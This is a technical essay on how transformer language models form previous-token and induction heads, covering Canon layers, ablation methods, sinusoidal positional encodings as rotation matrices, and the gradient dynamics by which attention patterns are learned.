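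The smaller experiments of 2025 give cleaner evidence on this point. In one artificial task, a model reads a shuffled list of links and must say where a chain of k links leads, without writing down the steps in between. With both models using full RoPE, the ordinary transformer's accuracy was close to zero at four links, while the one with Canon layers exceeded 50 per cent at eight. Allen-Zhu also tried Canon layers with fixed random weights, and these still helped noticeably, so the model doesn't need to learn how to weight neighbouring tokens. But adding 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 times the three preceding vectors could make performance worse. Random weights mark each offset differently, whereas the plain sum makes the tokens hard to tell apart. The induction circuit also needs information copied from the previous token to be distinguishable from the current token's own.

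Some of the 2025 results suggest that Canon layers do more than replace one layer of previous-token heads. Placing them in the first block alone recovered only a small fraction of the gain. In some cases they left accuracy on a single link unchanged and improved only the longer chains. They also helped when each link was 10 or more tokens long, well beyond their window of four. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that a local connection at every layer lets corrections from the loss reach earlier positions more directly, so the model learns the longer chains sooner. This seems plausible, though the experiments support it mostly by ruling out simpler explanations.

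The linear-memory models are a rough check on whether neighbour information is what helps. All of them already had one short convolution, and some have memory rules that may also mix nearby tokens. At 1.3 billion parameters, Canon layers raised the benchmark mean by 2.8 points for the model with the simplest memory rule, by 1.4 points for a model with a more elaborate rule, and not at all for Mamba2. Allen-Zhu takes this as a sign that much of the elaborate machinery was already mixing nearby tokens. At 8 billion parameters, the differences shrink to half a point or less.

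Canon layers change the keys, the values and the input to the MLP all at once. They help with direct prediction, joining word pieces and induction. Their gains measure the overall benefit of easy access to recent tokens, and we can't tell how much comes from any one use.

### Whether circuits create the heads

This suggests that the pressure to build induction circuits shapes previous-token heads, because induction improves prediction a good deal and requires the previous token's identity in the keys. It would also explain why a head would become sharp, which direct usefulness did not explain.

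Suppose the previous-token head gives 0.6 of its weight to the previous token and 0.4 to the one before it. In the fox example, "fox" then carries six tenths of the mark for "red", and "saw" carries four tenths. If a full mark scores 6, the induction head's scores are 3.6 and 2.4. Its weight on "fox" falls from 0.99 to 0.71, and "saw" receives 0.21. Copying errors of that size would hurt in exactly the cases where induction should be most reliable. (The later head could still undo the blur by combining two blurred heads, at the cost in noise described earlier, so this is a pressure towards sharpness and not a proof of it.)

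A later head cannot benefit from information about the previous token until an earlier head supplies some. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) explains how learning can begin in an idealised task. The model sees a list of pairs, each an item followed by its label, and then one of the items again, and must give that item's label. An untrained first-layer head spreads its attention evenly over everything earlier, so each label's vector already contains a faint trace of its item. Later positions contain that trace too, but more weakly, because they divide their attention among more tokens. The second layer can start to learn from this small difference. Once it has, the first layer receives a strong training signal to attend to the preceding item.

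Muşat and colleagues prove this for a simplified model in which training changes only 19 numbers. Three of these grow large: one makes labels attend to the items before them, one matches the query to the right label, and one outputs the label. When only those three were allowed to change, the circuit formed slightly faster. They also trained a standard two-layer transformer on such lists, and its first layer learned to attend from each position to the one before it.

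The loss in these experiments depends only on the final answer, so the previous token has no direct predictive value. The previous-token head must have formed because the later head uses its output. Being useful to a later circuit is therefore enough for such a head to form. In a language model, however, every position contributes to the loss, and the previous token is also directly useful for prediction.

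In the earlier "want to" example, a previous-token head at "to" can help predict "be" through the MLP or the output layer alone. Such trigram prediction requires neither a repeated phrase nor a second attention layer. The one-layer model described at the start contains a head that attends to either the current token or the previous one. Because the model has no later layer, that head must have learned the pattern for its direct effect on the prediction. The head doesn't attend only to the previous token, which would fit the idea that direct usefulness produces approximate previous-token heads and circuits make them more precise. However, one head in one small model is weak evidence for this idea.

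### What removing a head can settle

To test whether a previous-token head serves induction, researchers usually remove it from a trained model and check whether induction gets worse. If it does, the induction circuit depends on the head. But the head may have formed because it helped predict trigrams, and the induction circuit may have started using it later. Heads can take on new functions after they form. In the translation models of Voita and colleagues, some positional heads took on grammatical roles when other heads were pruned.

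A little arithmetic makes the gap plain. The training signal for a head's query-key matrix W is a sum over the ways the rest of the model uses the head's output:

gradient of W = part through later queries and keys + part through everything else

The final W is the starting W plus every step taken along this sum during training. Removing the head after training measures how much the finished model relies on it, not which parts of the sum built it. The part that built the head may have shrunk since, and a part that is large now may have been absent when the head formed.

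Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, reports replacing a previous-token head's attention in a two-layer model with exact attention to the previous token. This reversed 99 per cent of the increase in loss caused by removing the head. The head's contribution therefore comes almost entirely from attending to the previous token. But the replacement preserves every use of the head, so the 99 per cent figure doesn't separate trigram prediction from induction.

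Olsson and colleagues describe two kinds of ablation that could separate these uses. A full ablation removes everything the head contributes. A pattern-preserving ablation removes the head's contribution to the output and to what later heads copy, but keeps later heads attending where they attended before. If a previous-token head did nothing except guide an induction head, it would look essential under full ablation but almost worthless under pattern-preserving ablation, because the induction head would still attend to the right place. The difference between the two losses estimates how much of the head's value comes from its effect on where later heads attend. The paper's main ablation results use only the pattern-preserving method, so a small effect in those results doesn't show that a previous-token head is unimportant.

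Neither method can show why the head formed, nor can any other intervention on a finished model, including those on GPT-2's layer 4, head 11. Finding the cause requires changing something during training, as the smeared-key experiment does. A more selective version would leave the architecture alone and block only the gradient that reaches the first layer through later queries and keys. If equally sharp previous-token heads still formed, direct prediction would be enough to explain them. If the heads were blurred or didn't form, the gradient from later circuits would be a large part of the cause.

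## How sinusoidal encodings represent nearness and one-step shifts

A head can attend reliably to the previous token only if some query-key matrix W gives offset 1 the highest score. Whether such a matrix exists depends on the positional vectors. For sinusoidal encodings, we can work this out by hand, which separates two facts that the second premise tends to conflate: neighbouring positions have similar vectors, and a single matrix moves every position's vector back by one step.

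### Sines and cosines of the position

The encoding of Vaswani and colleagues has 512 numbers per position, arranged in 256 pairs. For pair i, counted from 0 to 255, the vector p_t contains

sin(ω_i t) and cos(ω_i t), where ω_i = 10000^(−2i/512)

The number ω_i is the pair's frequency. Each pair works like a clock hand that turns by ω_i radians from one token to the next, and the sine and cosine give the position of its tip. The fastest hand turns 1 radian (57 degrees) per token and completes a full turn in 6.3 tokens, while the slowest takes about 60,600. Each hand is about 3.5 per cent slower than the one before it.

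A version with only four numbers, and therefore frequencies 1 and 0.01, is small enough to print:

| Position | sin t | cos t | sin 0.01t | cos 0.01t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.540 | 0.010 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.909 | −0.416 | 0.020 | 1.000 |
| 3 | 0.141 | −0.990 | 0.030 | 1.000 |

The fast pair changes a great deal at each step and the slow pair hardly moves.

Vaswani and colleagues chose sinusoids partly for the fixed linear map between positions described earlier, and partly because they hoped sinusoids would let a model handle sequences longer than any in its training data. Translation quality was nearly identical when they used learned vectors instead, so their case for sinusoids relies more on the mathematics than on their results.

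### The dot product depends only on distance

Take one pair at positions t and s. Its contribution to the dot product of p_t and p_s is

sin(ωt) sin(ωs) + cos(ωt) cos(ωs) = cos(ω(t − s))

by the usual formula for the cosine of a difference. Adding up all the pairs gives the position kernel

K(d) = cos(ω_0 d) + cos(ω_1 d) + … + cos(ω_255 d), with d = t − s

The dot product of two positional encodings depends only on the distance between their positions. In the small table, it is 1.54 for positions 1 and 2 and also for positions 2 and 3. It is 0.58 for positions 1 and 3, and exactly 2 for each position with itself.

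A cosine has the same value at d and −d, so the kernel is the same for the token on the left and the token on the right. The kernel is highest at d = 0, where every cosine equals 1. Sinusoidal encodings represent nearness in this sense, and the kernel favours the current token over the previous one.

### One rotation steps back from every position

Moving back one token turns each clock hand back by its own angle ω. Written out for one pair, this is

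sin(ω(t − 1)) = cos ω · sin(ωt) − sin ω · cos(ωt)

cos(ω(t − 1)) = sin ω · sin(ωt) + cos ω · cos(ωt)

The coefficients on the right are constants. They form a 2 × 2 rotation matrix with rows (cos ω, −sin ω) and (sin ω, cos ω), and t appears nowhere in it. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the same matrix for a step forward of any length and makes the same observation. Placing the 256 rotations along the diagonal of one large matrix gives the shift matrix R, for which

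R p_t = p_(t−1) for every t

The same matrix works at position 5 and at position 5,000.

In the score p_t^T W p_s, the query vector is on the left, so a previous-token head needs the transpose of R (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged). With W = R^T,

p_t^T R^T p_s = (R p_t)^T p_s = K(t − 1 − s)

and the score peaks at s = t − 1. Setting W to R itself would move the peak to t + 1 and give a next-token head. One can read the formula in two ways, either as turning the query back by a step or as turning the key forward by a step, and the scores are the same.

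Applying the rotation k times gives a head that attends k tokens back, with exactly the same peak height and the same margin over neighbouring positions. The encoding can therefore represent an offset of seven tokens as easily as an offset of one. If gradient descent learns offset 1 more easily than offset 7, the cause must be the training signal or the starting weights.

### Scores and weights with 512 dimensions

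For the original encoding, the sum gives K(0) = 256, K(1) = 249.1, K(2) = 231.7 and K(3) = 211.7. The kernel then falls more slowly, to 196.7 at distance 4, 173.8 at distance 10 and about 112 at distance 100.

The table shows the scores from positions alone for two choices of W. The last two columns show the attention weights computed from the second choice's scores, with W multiplied by a gain of 1 or 0.1.

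| Offset | Score, W = identity | Score, W = R^T | Weight at gain 1 | Weight at gain 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (current) | 256.0 | 249.1 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| 1 (previous) | 249.1 | 256.0 | 0.998 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 231.7 | 249.1 | 0.001 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 211.7 | 231.7 | 0.000 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 196.7 | 211.7 | 0.000 | 0.01 |

With the identity matrix, which compares the two encodings directly, the current token scores highest and the previous token second. With the shift matrix, the previous token scores highest, and the current token and the one two back tie for second. The margin, which is the gap between the highest score and the next, is 6.9.

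The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the weights depend on the margin, not the 256. At gain 1, each of the two next-highest positions gets e^(−6.9), or 0.1 per cent, of the top position's weight. At gain 0.1, the margin shrinks to 0.69 and each gets half the top position's weight. Both heads give the most weight to the same position, but only the first would pass a strict test for a previous-token head. The second resembles the many partial previous-token heads in GPT-2 small. The original transformer has 64 numbers in each key, so it divides every score by 8, and W would have to be eight times R^T to reach gain 1.

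### Nearness and direction

Any square matrix is the sum of a symmetric part, which stays the same when rows and columns change places, and an antisymmetric part, which changes sign. For one pair of R^T, the symmetric part multiplies both coordinates by cos ω. The antisymmetric part has rows (0, sin ω) and (−sin ω, 0). Their contributions to the score at offset d, summed over all pairs, are

symmetric: sum of cos ω · cos(ωd)

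antisymmetric: sum of sin ω · sin(ωd)

The first is the same on both sides of the current token, so it can represent only nearness. The second is zero at the current token, positive for the tokens just before it and negative for those just after it, so it represents direction. For the original encoding, their values (rounded) are:

| Offset | Symmetric part | Antisymmetric part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
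| −1 (next) | 243.9 | −12.1 | 231.7 |
| 0 (current) | 249.1 | 0.0 | 249.1 |
| 1 (previous) | 243.9 | 12.1 | 256.0 |
| 2 | 230.4 | 18.7 | 249.1 |
| 3 | 214.2 | 17.5 | 231.7 |

The previous token scores highest only when the symmetric and antisymmetric parts are added together. With the symmetric part alone, the current token would score highest, by 5.2, and with the antisymmetric part alone, offset 2 would. Reversing the sign of the antisymmetric part turns the head into a next-token head, so the two kinds of positional head in a translation encoder need differ only in that sign.

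W can mix the symmetric and antisymmetric parts in a range of proportions and still favor the previous token. Suppose W is the symmetric part plus b times the antisymmetric part, so that b = 1 gives the true shift matrix. The previous token scores higher than the current one if 12.1b > 5.2, or b > 0.43, and higher than the token two back if b < 2.05. A head with b = 0.5 or b = 2 would therefore still attend most to the previous token, though by a smaller margin.

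In a language model, the causal mask removes the tokens on the right, so a head could in principle attend to the previous token without the antisymmetric part of W. For example, if a symmetric W gives weights of −1 and 3.3 to two pairs with frequencies 1 and 0.5, the scores at offsets 0, 1 and 2 are 2.30, 2.36 and 2.20. The previous token scores highest, but by only 0.06, whereas rotating the same two pairs with weights of 1 gives a lead of 0.58. The symmetric solution depends on large terms that nearly cancel, and a head seems unlikely to rely on it.

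### Why the fast pairs do most of the work

Each pair adds 1 − cos ω to the margin. For small ω this is close to ω²/2, so a hand that turns half as fast contributes a quarter as much. The fastest pair contributes 0.46 and a pair with frequency 0.01 contributes 0.00005. Sorted from fast to slow, the 256 pairs divide the margin of 6.9 very unevenly:

| Pairs | Tokens per full turn | Share of the margin |
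|---|---|---|
| 1 to 32 | 6.3 to 19 | 6.18 |
| 33 to 64 | 20 to 61 | 0.65 |
| 65 to 128 | 63 to 606 | 0.07 |
| 129 to 256 | 628 to 60,600 | 0.0007 |

The fastest eighth of the pairs supplies 90 per cent of the margin, and the slower half supplies almost nothing.

Neighbouring encodings are very similar: K(1) is 97 per cent of K(0), which means the two vectors are 13 degrees apart. Most of that similarity comes from the slow pairs, which barely change between neighbouring positions. These pairs add nearly the same amount to the score of every nearby token, and any amount common to all the scores cancels in the softmax. A head therefore separates the previous token from its neighbours using the pairs that differ most between neighbouring positions. If neighbouring encodings were more alike, the margin between the scores would be smaller and the head would need a higher gain.

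The slow pairs instead help distinguish the previous token from earlier ones, because fast pairs soon repeat their values. The fastest pair returns almost exactly to its starting point after 44 tokens, which is seven full turns. On that pair alone, offset 45 would score practically as high as offset 1, and even offset 7 would score 0.96 against 1, well above the current token's 0.54. Other pairs complete their turns at different distances, so adding their scores removes these false matches.

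No head in the original model could have used all 256 pairs, so it matters that so few are enough. A head's queries and keys have 64 numbers each, so W can act on at most 64 independent directions, and rotating one pair uses two of them. One head can therefore rotate at most 32 pairs. If it rotates the fastest 32 and drops the rest, the previous token scores 32.0 and its neighbours score 25.8. At gain 1, each neighbour then gets 0.2 per cent of the previous token's weight instead of 0.1 per cent.

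Using many pairs also makes a head less vulnerable to dropout. During training, Vaswani and colleagues applied dropout to the sum of the token embedding and the positional encoding, setting each number to zero with a probability of 10 per cent. At any position, a given pair therefore loses at least one of its two numbers 19 per cent of the time. A head that depended on one or two pairs would often lose the position altogether, while a head that used 30 would lose only part of the margin.

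### How large the weights must be

The figures so far apply to only one size of encoding. Kong and colleagues prove general versions as steps towards a bound on how well transformers can learn to predict text. They consider a document of T tokens and an encoding with A sine-cosine pairs, whose frequencies are T^(−1/A), T^(−2/A) and so on down to 1/T. The slowest pair therefore rotates by at most one radian over the whole document.

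Their first lemma concerns the margin. The dot product of an encoding with itself is A, and its dot product with the encoding of any other position is at most

A − 1/(3T^(2/A))

The proof uses one hand that clearly separates the two positions. On the slowest hand, the angle between them is less than 1 radian. Each faster hand multiplies that angle by T^(1/A), and on the fastest hand it is at least T^(−1/A), because the positions are at least one token apart. The proof picks the slowest hand on which the angle is at least T^(−1/A). The angle on this hand is at most 1 radian, because on any slower hand it is less than T^(−1/A). For angles x up to 1, cos x is at most 1 − x²/3, so this hand alone lowers the dot product by at least 1/(3T^(2/A)). Kong and colleagues suspect that someone had already proved this, but they could not find it in the literature.

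Because of the exponent 2/A, the margin depends strongly on the number of pairs. Suppose a document has 1,000 tokens and the encoding has a single pair with frequency 1/1000. Two neighbouring positions then have a dot product of 0.9999995, so the margin is 0.0000005. As Kong and colleagues remark, a head that always took the highest score could still tell the two apart, but a softmax needs enormous weights to do so. Keeping the combined attention weight on the two nearest positions to 1 per cent of the weight on the target would take a gain of about ten million. With 14 pairs, the lemma guarantees a margin of 0.12, and the actual margin for neighbouring positions is 0.29.

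The second lemma turns the margin into a previous-token head. It states that one attention head can copy the content from r places back, for any chosen r, to every position that has a token there. Kong and colleagues build W from the same rotations as above, with each angle multiplied by r. The error is at most

2T^(1 − log T)

provided that the model may use weights as large as 9(log T)² and vectors of at least 8 log T numbers, where log is the natural logarithm. For 1,000 tokens, that means weights of about 430, vectors of length 56 and an error of about 4 × 10^−18. No language model needs such accuracy. If it were enough to hold all the rivals together to 1 per cent of the winner's weight, the same argument would allow weights of about 95. The requirement also grows slowly with length, since doubling the document to 2,000 tokens raises the 430 only to 520.

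These are worst-case bounds, and the first uses only one of the A hands. For 256 pairs and 10,000 tokens, it guarantees a margin of 0.31, although neighbouring positions in that encoding are 6.4 apart.

The assumptions are in some respects more generous than those of a real model. Most importantly, the positional numbers occupy half of each vector and the token's content occupies the other half, so W can use either half without involving the other. Kong and colleagues also use T, the document's own length, as the base of the frequencies, where Vaswani and colleagues fixed it at 10,000. They let W be any matrix with bounded entries, without limiting it to 64 directions. However, they use no causal mask, which makes the head's task slightly harder. The lemmas show only that suitable weights exist, not how training might reach them.

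### What the tokens add to the score

The original design adds the encoding to the token embedding, so the two share all 512 numbers. The score therefore has the four parts given in the first section: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position.

*Momentum Attention* (2026) derives the same expansion for a simpler case, in which the encoding goes into the query and key without passing through W. It describes the result as additive interference between content and position, and notes that only the last part represents relative position.

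With a trained W, even the last part depends on the offset alone (over a long enough text) only if W rotates and rescales each pair separately and does nothing else. Such a W has two free numbers per pair, or 512 in total, while the full matrix has 262,144 entries. Otherwise, the last part also depends on the absolute positions. For example, flipping the sign of one coordinate in a pair produces a term in cos(ω(t + s)), which rises and falls along the text. A head that has only approximately learned the shift matrix may therefore attend more sharply at some positions than at others.

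To see how much the first three parts can disturb the pattern, suppose that every number in a token embedding is random, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Vaswani and colleagues multiply their embeddings by √512, or 22.6. If the stored values start with a standard deviation of 1/√512, a common choice, σ is 1 after this step. A typical embedding then has length 22.6, while every positional vector has length 16. With W equal to the full R^T, the parts have these sizes:

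| Part of the score | Typical size when σ = 1 |
|---|---|
| Token with token | 0 ± 23 for a different token, about 498 for the same token |
| Token with position | 0 ± 16, but changing by only ± 3.7 from one position s to the next |
| Position with token | 0 ± 16, separately for each token |
| Position with position | 256 at offset 1, 249 at offsets 0 and 2 |

The shift matrix is very close to the identity except in its fastest pairs, so it matches an embedding with itself almost perfectly. This match adds 498 to the current token's score, bringing it to about 747, while the previous token scores about 256, give or take 30. Any earlier copy of the current token gets the same bonus. So a matrix that finds the previous token from positions alone finds copies of the current token when it also acts on embeddings of this size.

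Raising the gain does not help, because it multiplies all four parts equally, and the position part has to grow relative to the others. If the embeddings were ten times smaller, with σ = 0.1, the bonus for a token matched with itself would fall to 5.0. That would still reduce the previous token's margin from 6.9 to 1.9, which is less than the random differences of about 2.2, most of them from the third part. The current token would still outscore the previous one at about one position in five, and a higher gain would only put more attention on the wrong token there.

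The head does considerably better if W rotates only the fastest 32 pairs, with σ still at 0.1. The bonus drops to 0.5, because only 64 of the 512 numbers contribute, while the margin stays at 6.2. The random differences are mostly below 1. At gain 1, this head would give nearly all its attention to the previous token in almost any text. The limit of 64 numbers per key therefore does the head little harm and removes most of the interference, although it looks like a handicap when one considers positions alone.

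Training can produce such a state either by keeping the token embeddings small in the coordinates of the fast pairs or by making W use directions in which positions vary and embeddings do not. There seems to be room for this, since the head needs only an eighth of the coordinates. But a model with added encodings has to learn the separation that Kong and colleagues assume, and it will probably learn it imperfectly. This is consistent with the two-layer model from the first section, whose previous-token head became much less precise once tokens were present.

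Content can also steer a head usefully. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, construct a head that looks a fixed number of tokens back only when the current token is of a chosen kind, and attends to the first position otherwise. The query holds the positional vector p_t, followed by a copy of p_1 multiplied by a number c that depends on the current token. The key holds p_s turned forward by ℓ steps, followed by p_s itself. Apart from an overall gain, the score is

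K(t − s − ℓ) + c · K(s − 1)

For the chosen token, c is zero and the first term puts the peak at offset ℓ, but for every other token, c is large and the second term puts the peak at position 1. The second term belongs to the token-with-position part of the expansion, which acted as noise above.

Zhu and colleagues need such heads to process a list of links in a network, in which a special marker follows the two end points of each link. At the marker, one head attends to the previous token and another to the token before that. They also trained a two-layer model on this task, and in its first layer each marker likewise gives nearly all its attention to the two tokens before it. We cannot tell from this pattern whether the trained weights contain the rotation, and the construction again keeps content and position in separate coordinates. But the construction does show that a head can attend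 precisely to the previous token at some tokens and ignore it at all others, much like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B.

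## How gradient descent finds the pattern

A suitable query-key matrix exists, but gradient descent has to find it using only the loss. The loss depends on a head's attention scores only through the head's output.

### How the loss changes a score

Write v_s for the vector that a head would copy from position s, after its value-output path, and α(t,s) for the attention weight. The head's output at position t is the weighted average

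o_t = sum over s of α(t,s) v_s

Let g_t be the direction in which a small change to o_t lowers the loss fastest. Now raise a single score a(t,s) by a small amount δ. The softmax raises the weight on s by α(t,s)(1 − α(t,s))δ and lowers the weight on every other position r by α(t,r)α(t,s)δ, since the weights still have to sum to one. Adding up these changes, the output moves by α(t,s)(v_s − o_t)δ. The loss falls by the dot product of that movement with g_t, so gradient descent pushes each score in proportion to

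α(t,s) × g_t · (v_s − o_t)

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, derive the same formula with the opposite sign convention. A position gains attention if its vector would lower the loss more than the head's current output does, and loses attention if it would lower the loss less. *Scaled-Dot-Product Attention as One-Sided Entropic Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that this has the same form as a reinforcement learning update rule that makes an action more likely when its reward is above average.

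Suppose a head at "to" in the text "I want to be" spreads its attention evenly over "I", "want" and "to". The model gives "be" and "the" a probability of one half each. The vector copied from "want" would raise the output score of "be" by 1, and the other two vectors would change nothing. The next token is "be", so the vector from "want" is worth 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5 and the others are worth 0. The average is 0.167. The push on the attention score for "want" is its attention weight, one third, times 0.5 − 0.167, or +0.111, and the push on each of the others is −0.056. The pushes at any position sum to zero because the attention weights always sum to 1.

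This signal takes the place of a label on "want", because the head would have predicted better by looking there more.

The gradient on a position's score also depends on how much attention the position already has. If the previous token has attention weight α and all the other positions share the same value vector, the gradient on the previous token's score is proportional to α(1 − α). This factor is about 0.01 when the weight is 1 per cent, 0.25 at 50 per cent, and 0.01 again at 99 per cent. In a long text, a head that starts by attending evenly gives each token very little weight, so it learns slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again as its attention concentrates on the previous token.

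### Which gains add up

Training adjusts the matrix W, from which the scores a(t,s) = x_t^T W x_s are computed. A gradient step that raises or lowers one score adds a multiple of x_t x_s^T to W. The entries of x_t x_s^T are the products of each number in x_t with each number in x_s. Since x_t = e_t + p_t, this update again has four parts, including a token part e_t e_s^T and a position part p_t p_s^T.

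In the example, the token part strengthens the match between "to" and "want" wherever they occur, and the position part strengthens the match between position 3 and position 2. In "They went to the shop", the useful token for "to" is "went", again at offset 1. In "She went back to the shop", it is also "went", but at offset 2. An update to a token pair helps only where that pair occurs, while every position in every text contributes to the position part.

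Gains at a given offset vary widely between positions, and many are negative, but a small average advantage outweighs this variation when summed over enough positions. For example, if the average gain at offset 1 is 0.1 and individual gains typically differ from it by 1, then the gains over 10,000 independent positions add up to 1,000, give or take 100.

*Scan and Snap* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) analyses the token part alone, in a one-layer model without positional encoding. It proves that attention grows towards tokens that are distinctive of one next token, and shrinks for common tokens, such as "the", that occur before many different ones. Ordinary training builds this preference for distinctive tokens at the same time as the positional preference, so we should expect heads that mix the two.

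Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, studied both parts on natural text. Their model has one trainable number for each offset, which it adds to the attention score. They proved that early in training this number is proportional to how well tokens at that offset predict the next token, averaged over the corpus and judged by the associations the model has learned so far. The offset that predicts best on average therefore gets the largest number, whether or not it is offset 1. In a three-layer model trained on TinyStories with a small learning rate, the cosine similarity between the predicted and actual weights stayed above 0.998 for the output, value and query-key matrices.

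### What accumulates with sinusoids

If offset 1 has the largest average gain, W accumulates a multiple of the sum of p_t p_(t−1)^T over positions. In *Birth of a Transformer*, Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) write a previous-token head in this form, but with random position vectors that are nearly perpendicular. The sum is then a lookup table. The term for position 5 makes position 5 attend to position 4 and does nothing for position 6, so training has to learn every position separately. In their experiments, the head learned the first 64 positions much faster than later ones.

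Sinusoidal vectors overlap, which changes the result. For one sine-cosine pair of frequency ω, two of the four entries of p_t p_(t−1)^T are

sin(ωt) sin(ω(t − 1)) = ½ cos ω − ½ cos(ω(2t − 1))

sin(ωt) cos(ω(t − 1)) = ½ sin ω + ½ sin(ω(2t − 1))

The first term on each right-hand side is the same at every position, while the second oscillates between positive and negative as the position changes. When we sum over T positions, the constant terms add up in proportion to T and the oscillating terms mostly cancel. The other two entries behave the same way, so the sum is approximately T/2 times the matrix with rows (cos ω, sin ω) and (−sin ω, cos ω). This matrix is the block for that pair in R^T, the transposed shift matrix that makes a head attend to the previous token.

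Repeated gains at offset 1 therefore build the rotation directly, and every position strengthens it. The same calculation for offset k gives a rotation by k steps, also with a factor of T/2, so here too the encoding doesn't favour offset 1.

The approximation is more accurate for longer texts, because T/2 grows with length while the swinging terms leave a remainder of at most 1/(2 sin ω) in each entry. For 512 tokens, T/2 is 256, and the remainder is at most 0.6 at frequency 1, at most 5 at frequency 0.1 and at most 50 at frequency 0.01. For much slower pairs, the text ends before the terms cancel. The slowest pairs stay close to (0, 1) throughout the text, so their sum is nearly T times a matrix with a single 1 in one corner, which adds about the same amount to every score.

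The average in the gradient formula removes most of this. Because the pushes at each position sum to zero, W accumulates p_t times the difference between p_(t−1) and the average of the position vectors the head attends to. This difference is close to zero for the slowest pairs, so they add little to W. That has little effect on the head, since those pairs contribute almost nothing to the margin.

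The sum also contains entries that link pairs of different frequencies. These entries are zero in the shift matrix, but in the sum they cancel only if the text is long enough for the two clock hands to drift a full turn apart. The two fastest hands take about 180 tokens, while two neighbouring hands with frequencies near 0.1 take about 1,800. In a text of 512 tokens, the entries linking such neighbours are almost as large as the entries for the rotation. The accumulated matrix is therefore a blurred version of the shift matrix, and its scores depend somewhat on absolute position.

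The causal mask adds to the blur at the start of training. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each visible token a weight of 1/t at position t, so early positions contribute most. For 512 tokens, the factor of 256 shrinks to 2.9, and the remainder at frequency 0.1 rises from at most 2 per cent of the rotation to about 20 per cent.

### Why learning starts slowly

So far, we have assumed that the vectors v_s already contain something useful, which isn't true of an untrained model. If the value-output path gives zero for every token, then v_s and o_t are both zero, and so is the gradient for every attention score. If the path has small random weights, the vector copied from "want" is as likely to lower the output score of "be" as to raise it. The gradients for attention scores at offset 1 then differ in sign from token to token and cancel over a corpus.

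The values do receive a consistent signal, even when attention is spread evenly. Gradient descent moves v_s along the sum of α(t,s) g_t over all the positions t that attend to s. The head can learn that "be" is more likely when "want" occurs somewhere earlier, and after that it matters where the head attends. Agarwal and colleagues describe the resulting feedback, in which a position with a helpful value vector attracts attention, and the extra attention moves its vector further in the direction that helps.

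Weak associations are at a double disadvantage because the values must be learned too. If "want to" leads to "be" in 90 per cent of cases, the vector from "want" is worth 0.5 in those cases and −0.5 otherwise, which averages 0.4. If it leads to "be" in 60 per cent of cases, the average is 0.1, a quarter as large. But early in training, the vector itself also grows in proportion to that average, so the push on the score is one sixteenth as large. The gain in bits fell by a similar factor, about eighteen, in the earlier version of this example.

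Snell, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns*, described this order of learning in an older type of translation model, a recurrent network with one attention head. They froze its attention at uniform weights, and it still learned which words translate which. They then compared this frozen-attention model with a normally trained one on a standard set of translated talks. For 36 per cent of output words, the input word that the normal model attended to most was in the top 5 per cent of input words as ranked by the frozen-attention model's word knowledge, against about 7 per cent expected by chance.

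The next experiment made this knowledge hard to acquire. The network had to copy its input, and every input contained the same 40 words in a different order. Each output word therefore occurred equally often with each input word, so a network with uniform attention could not learn which words matched. Some of the 20 training runs failed, but all 20 succeeded when each input used 40 words drawn from a set of 60.

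Another of their experiments shows that useful values are not enough. The network always learned to copy 40 words in order within 300 steps, but it never learned to output them in a fixed, scrambled order. Word knowledge under uniform attention is the same in both tasks, so the difference must come from how easily the network can produce the required attention scores. Snell and colleagues attribute it to recurrent networks' built-in tendency to attend in order. A transformer has no recurrence, so any comparable help has to come from its positional encoding.

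Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, put the slow start into equations. Their simplified model sees T random vectors of length d and must apply an unknown matrix to the last one, ignoring the rest. Let w measure how much of that matrix the model has learned, and let D be the score of the last vector minus the score of any other. Both start at zero, and at first they grow at the rates

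rate of w = (1 + D)/(T√d)

rate of D = w/(T√d)

Attention doesn't change until w does. With time measured in units of T√d, w reaches 0.1 after 0.1 units, when D is only 0.005. The loss stays nearly flat, then drops suddenly once w and D reinforce each other. In simulations, the plateau's length grew as T^0.99 and d^0.49, so doubling the context roughly doubled its length. A standard two-layer transformer on a harder version of the task also had a plateau, but with exponents of 0.80 for T and 1.29 for d. This plateau was substantially longer with plain gradient descent than with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each weight's steps.

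Repeating a vector across training examples shortens the plateau. For vectors of length 64, the formula predicts a plateau about a quarter as long if the same vector fills the relevant position in half of the examples. The model quickly learns what to do with the frequent vector, which draws attention to the right position. That attention then helps it learn the rarer vectors. Very common words might help a previous-token head form in the same way, although the study did not test this.

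Models with several layers show the same delay. Bietti and colleagues froze different matrices of a two-layer model for the first 300 steps of an induction task. The second layer's output matrix could learn the right associations alone, with nearly even attention, but training the query-key matrices achieved nothing until the output matrix had learned. The previous-token head was the last part of this circuit to become learnable. In the analysis of Im and colleagues, the output matrix grows in proportion to the number of steps, the value matrices to the square of that number, and the query-key and positional terms to its fourth power. Early in training, doubling the number of steps would therefore roughly double the output matrix and multiply the query-key and positional terms by sixteen.

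### Recovering a position from the data

The toy model in *Sparse attention 4* is about the smallest example of a positional pattern forming. It has one attention layer, no MLP, and two-dimensional vectors. It reads four tokens from a vocabulary of 30 and must output the third, the token before the last. It needed positional embeddings to learn this task. During training, the positional vector for the third position moved in the opposite direction from the other three, roughly along (1, 1).

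The trained W had rows (−0.41, 1.35) and (0.19, −2.25). For two vectors equal to (1, 1), the score is the sum of these four entries, about −1.1, so W lowers the score between positions on the same side and raises it between positions on opposite sides. The last position therefore attends mainly to the third. The solution was approximate, and it got worse with a larger vocabulary or a longer context.

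This is a previous-token head only in a limited sense. The model's output is read only at the last position, so the head has to attend to one fixed position rather than learn to look one step back from every position. The correct output is also the previous token itself, which makes that token as useful as it could be.

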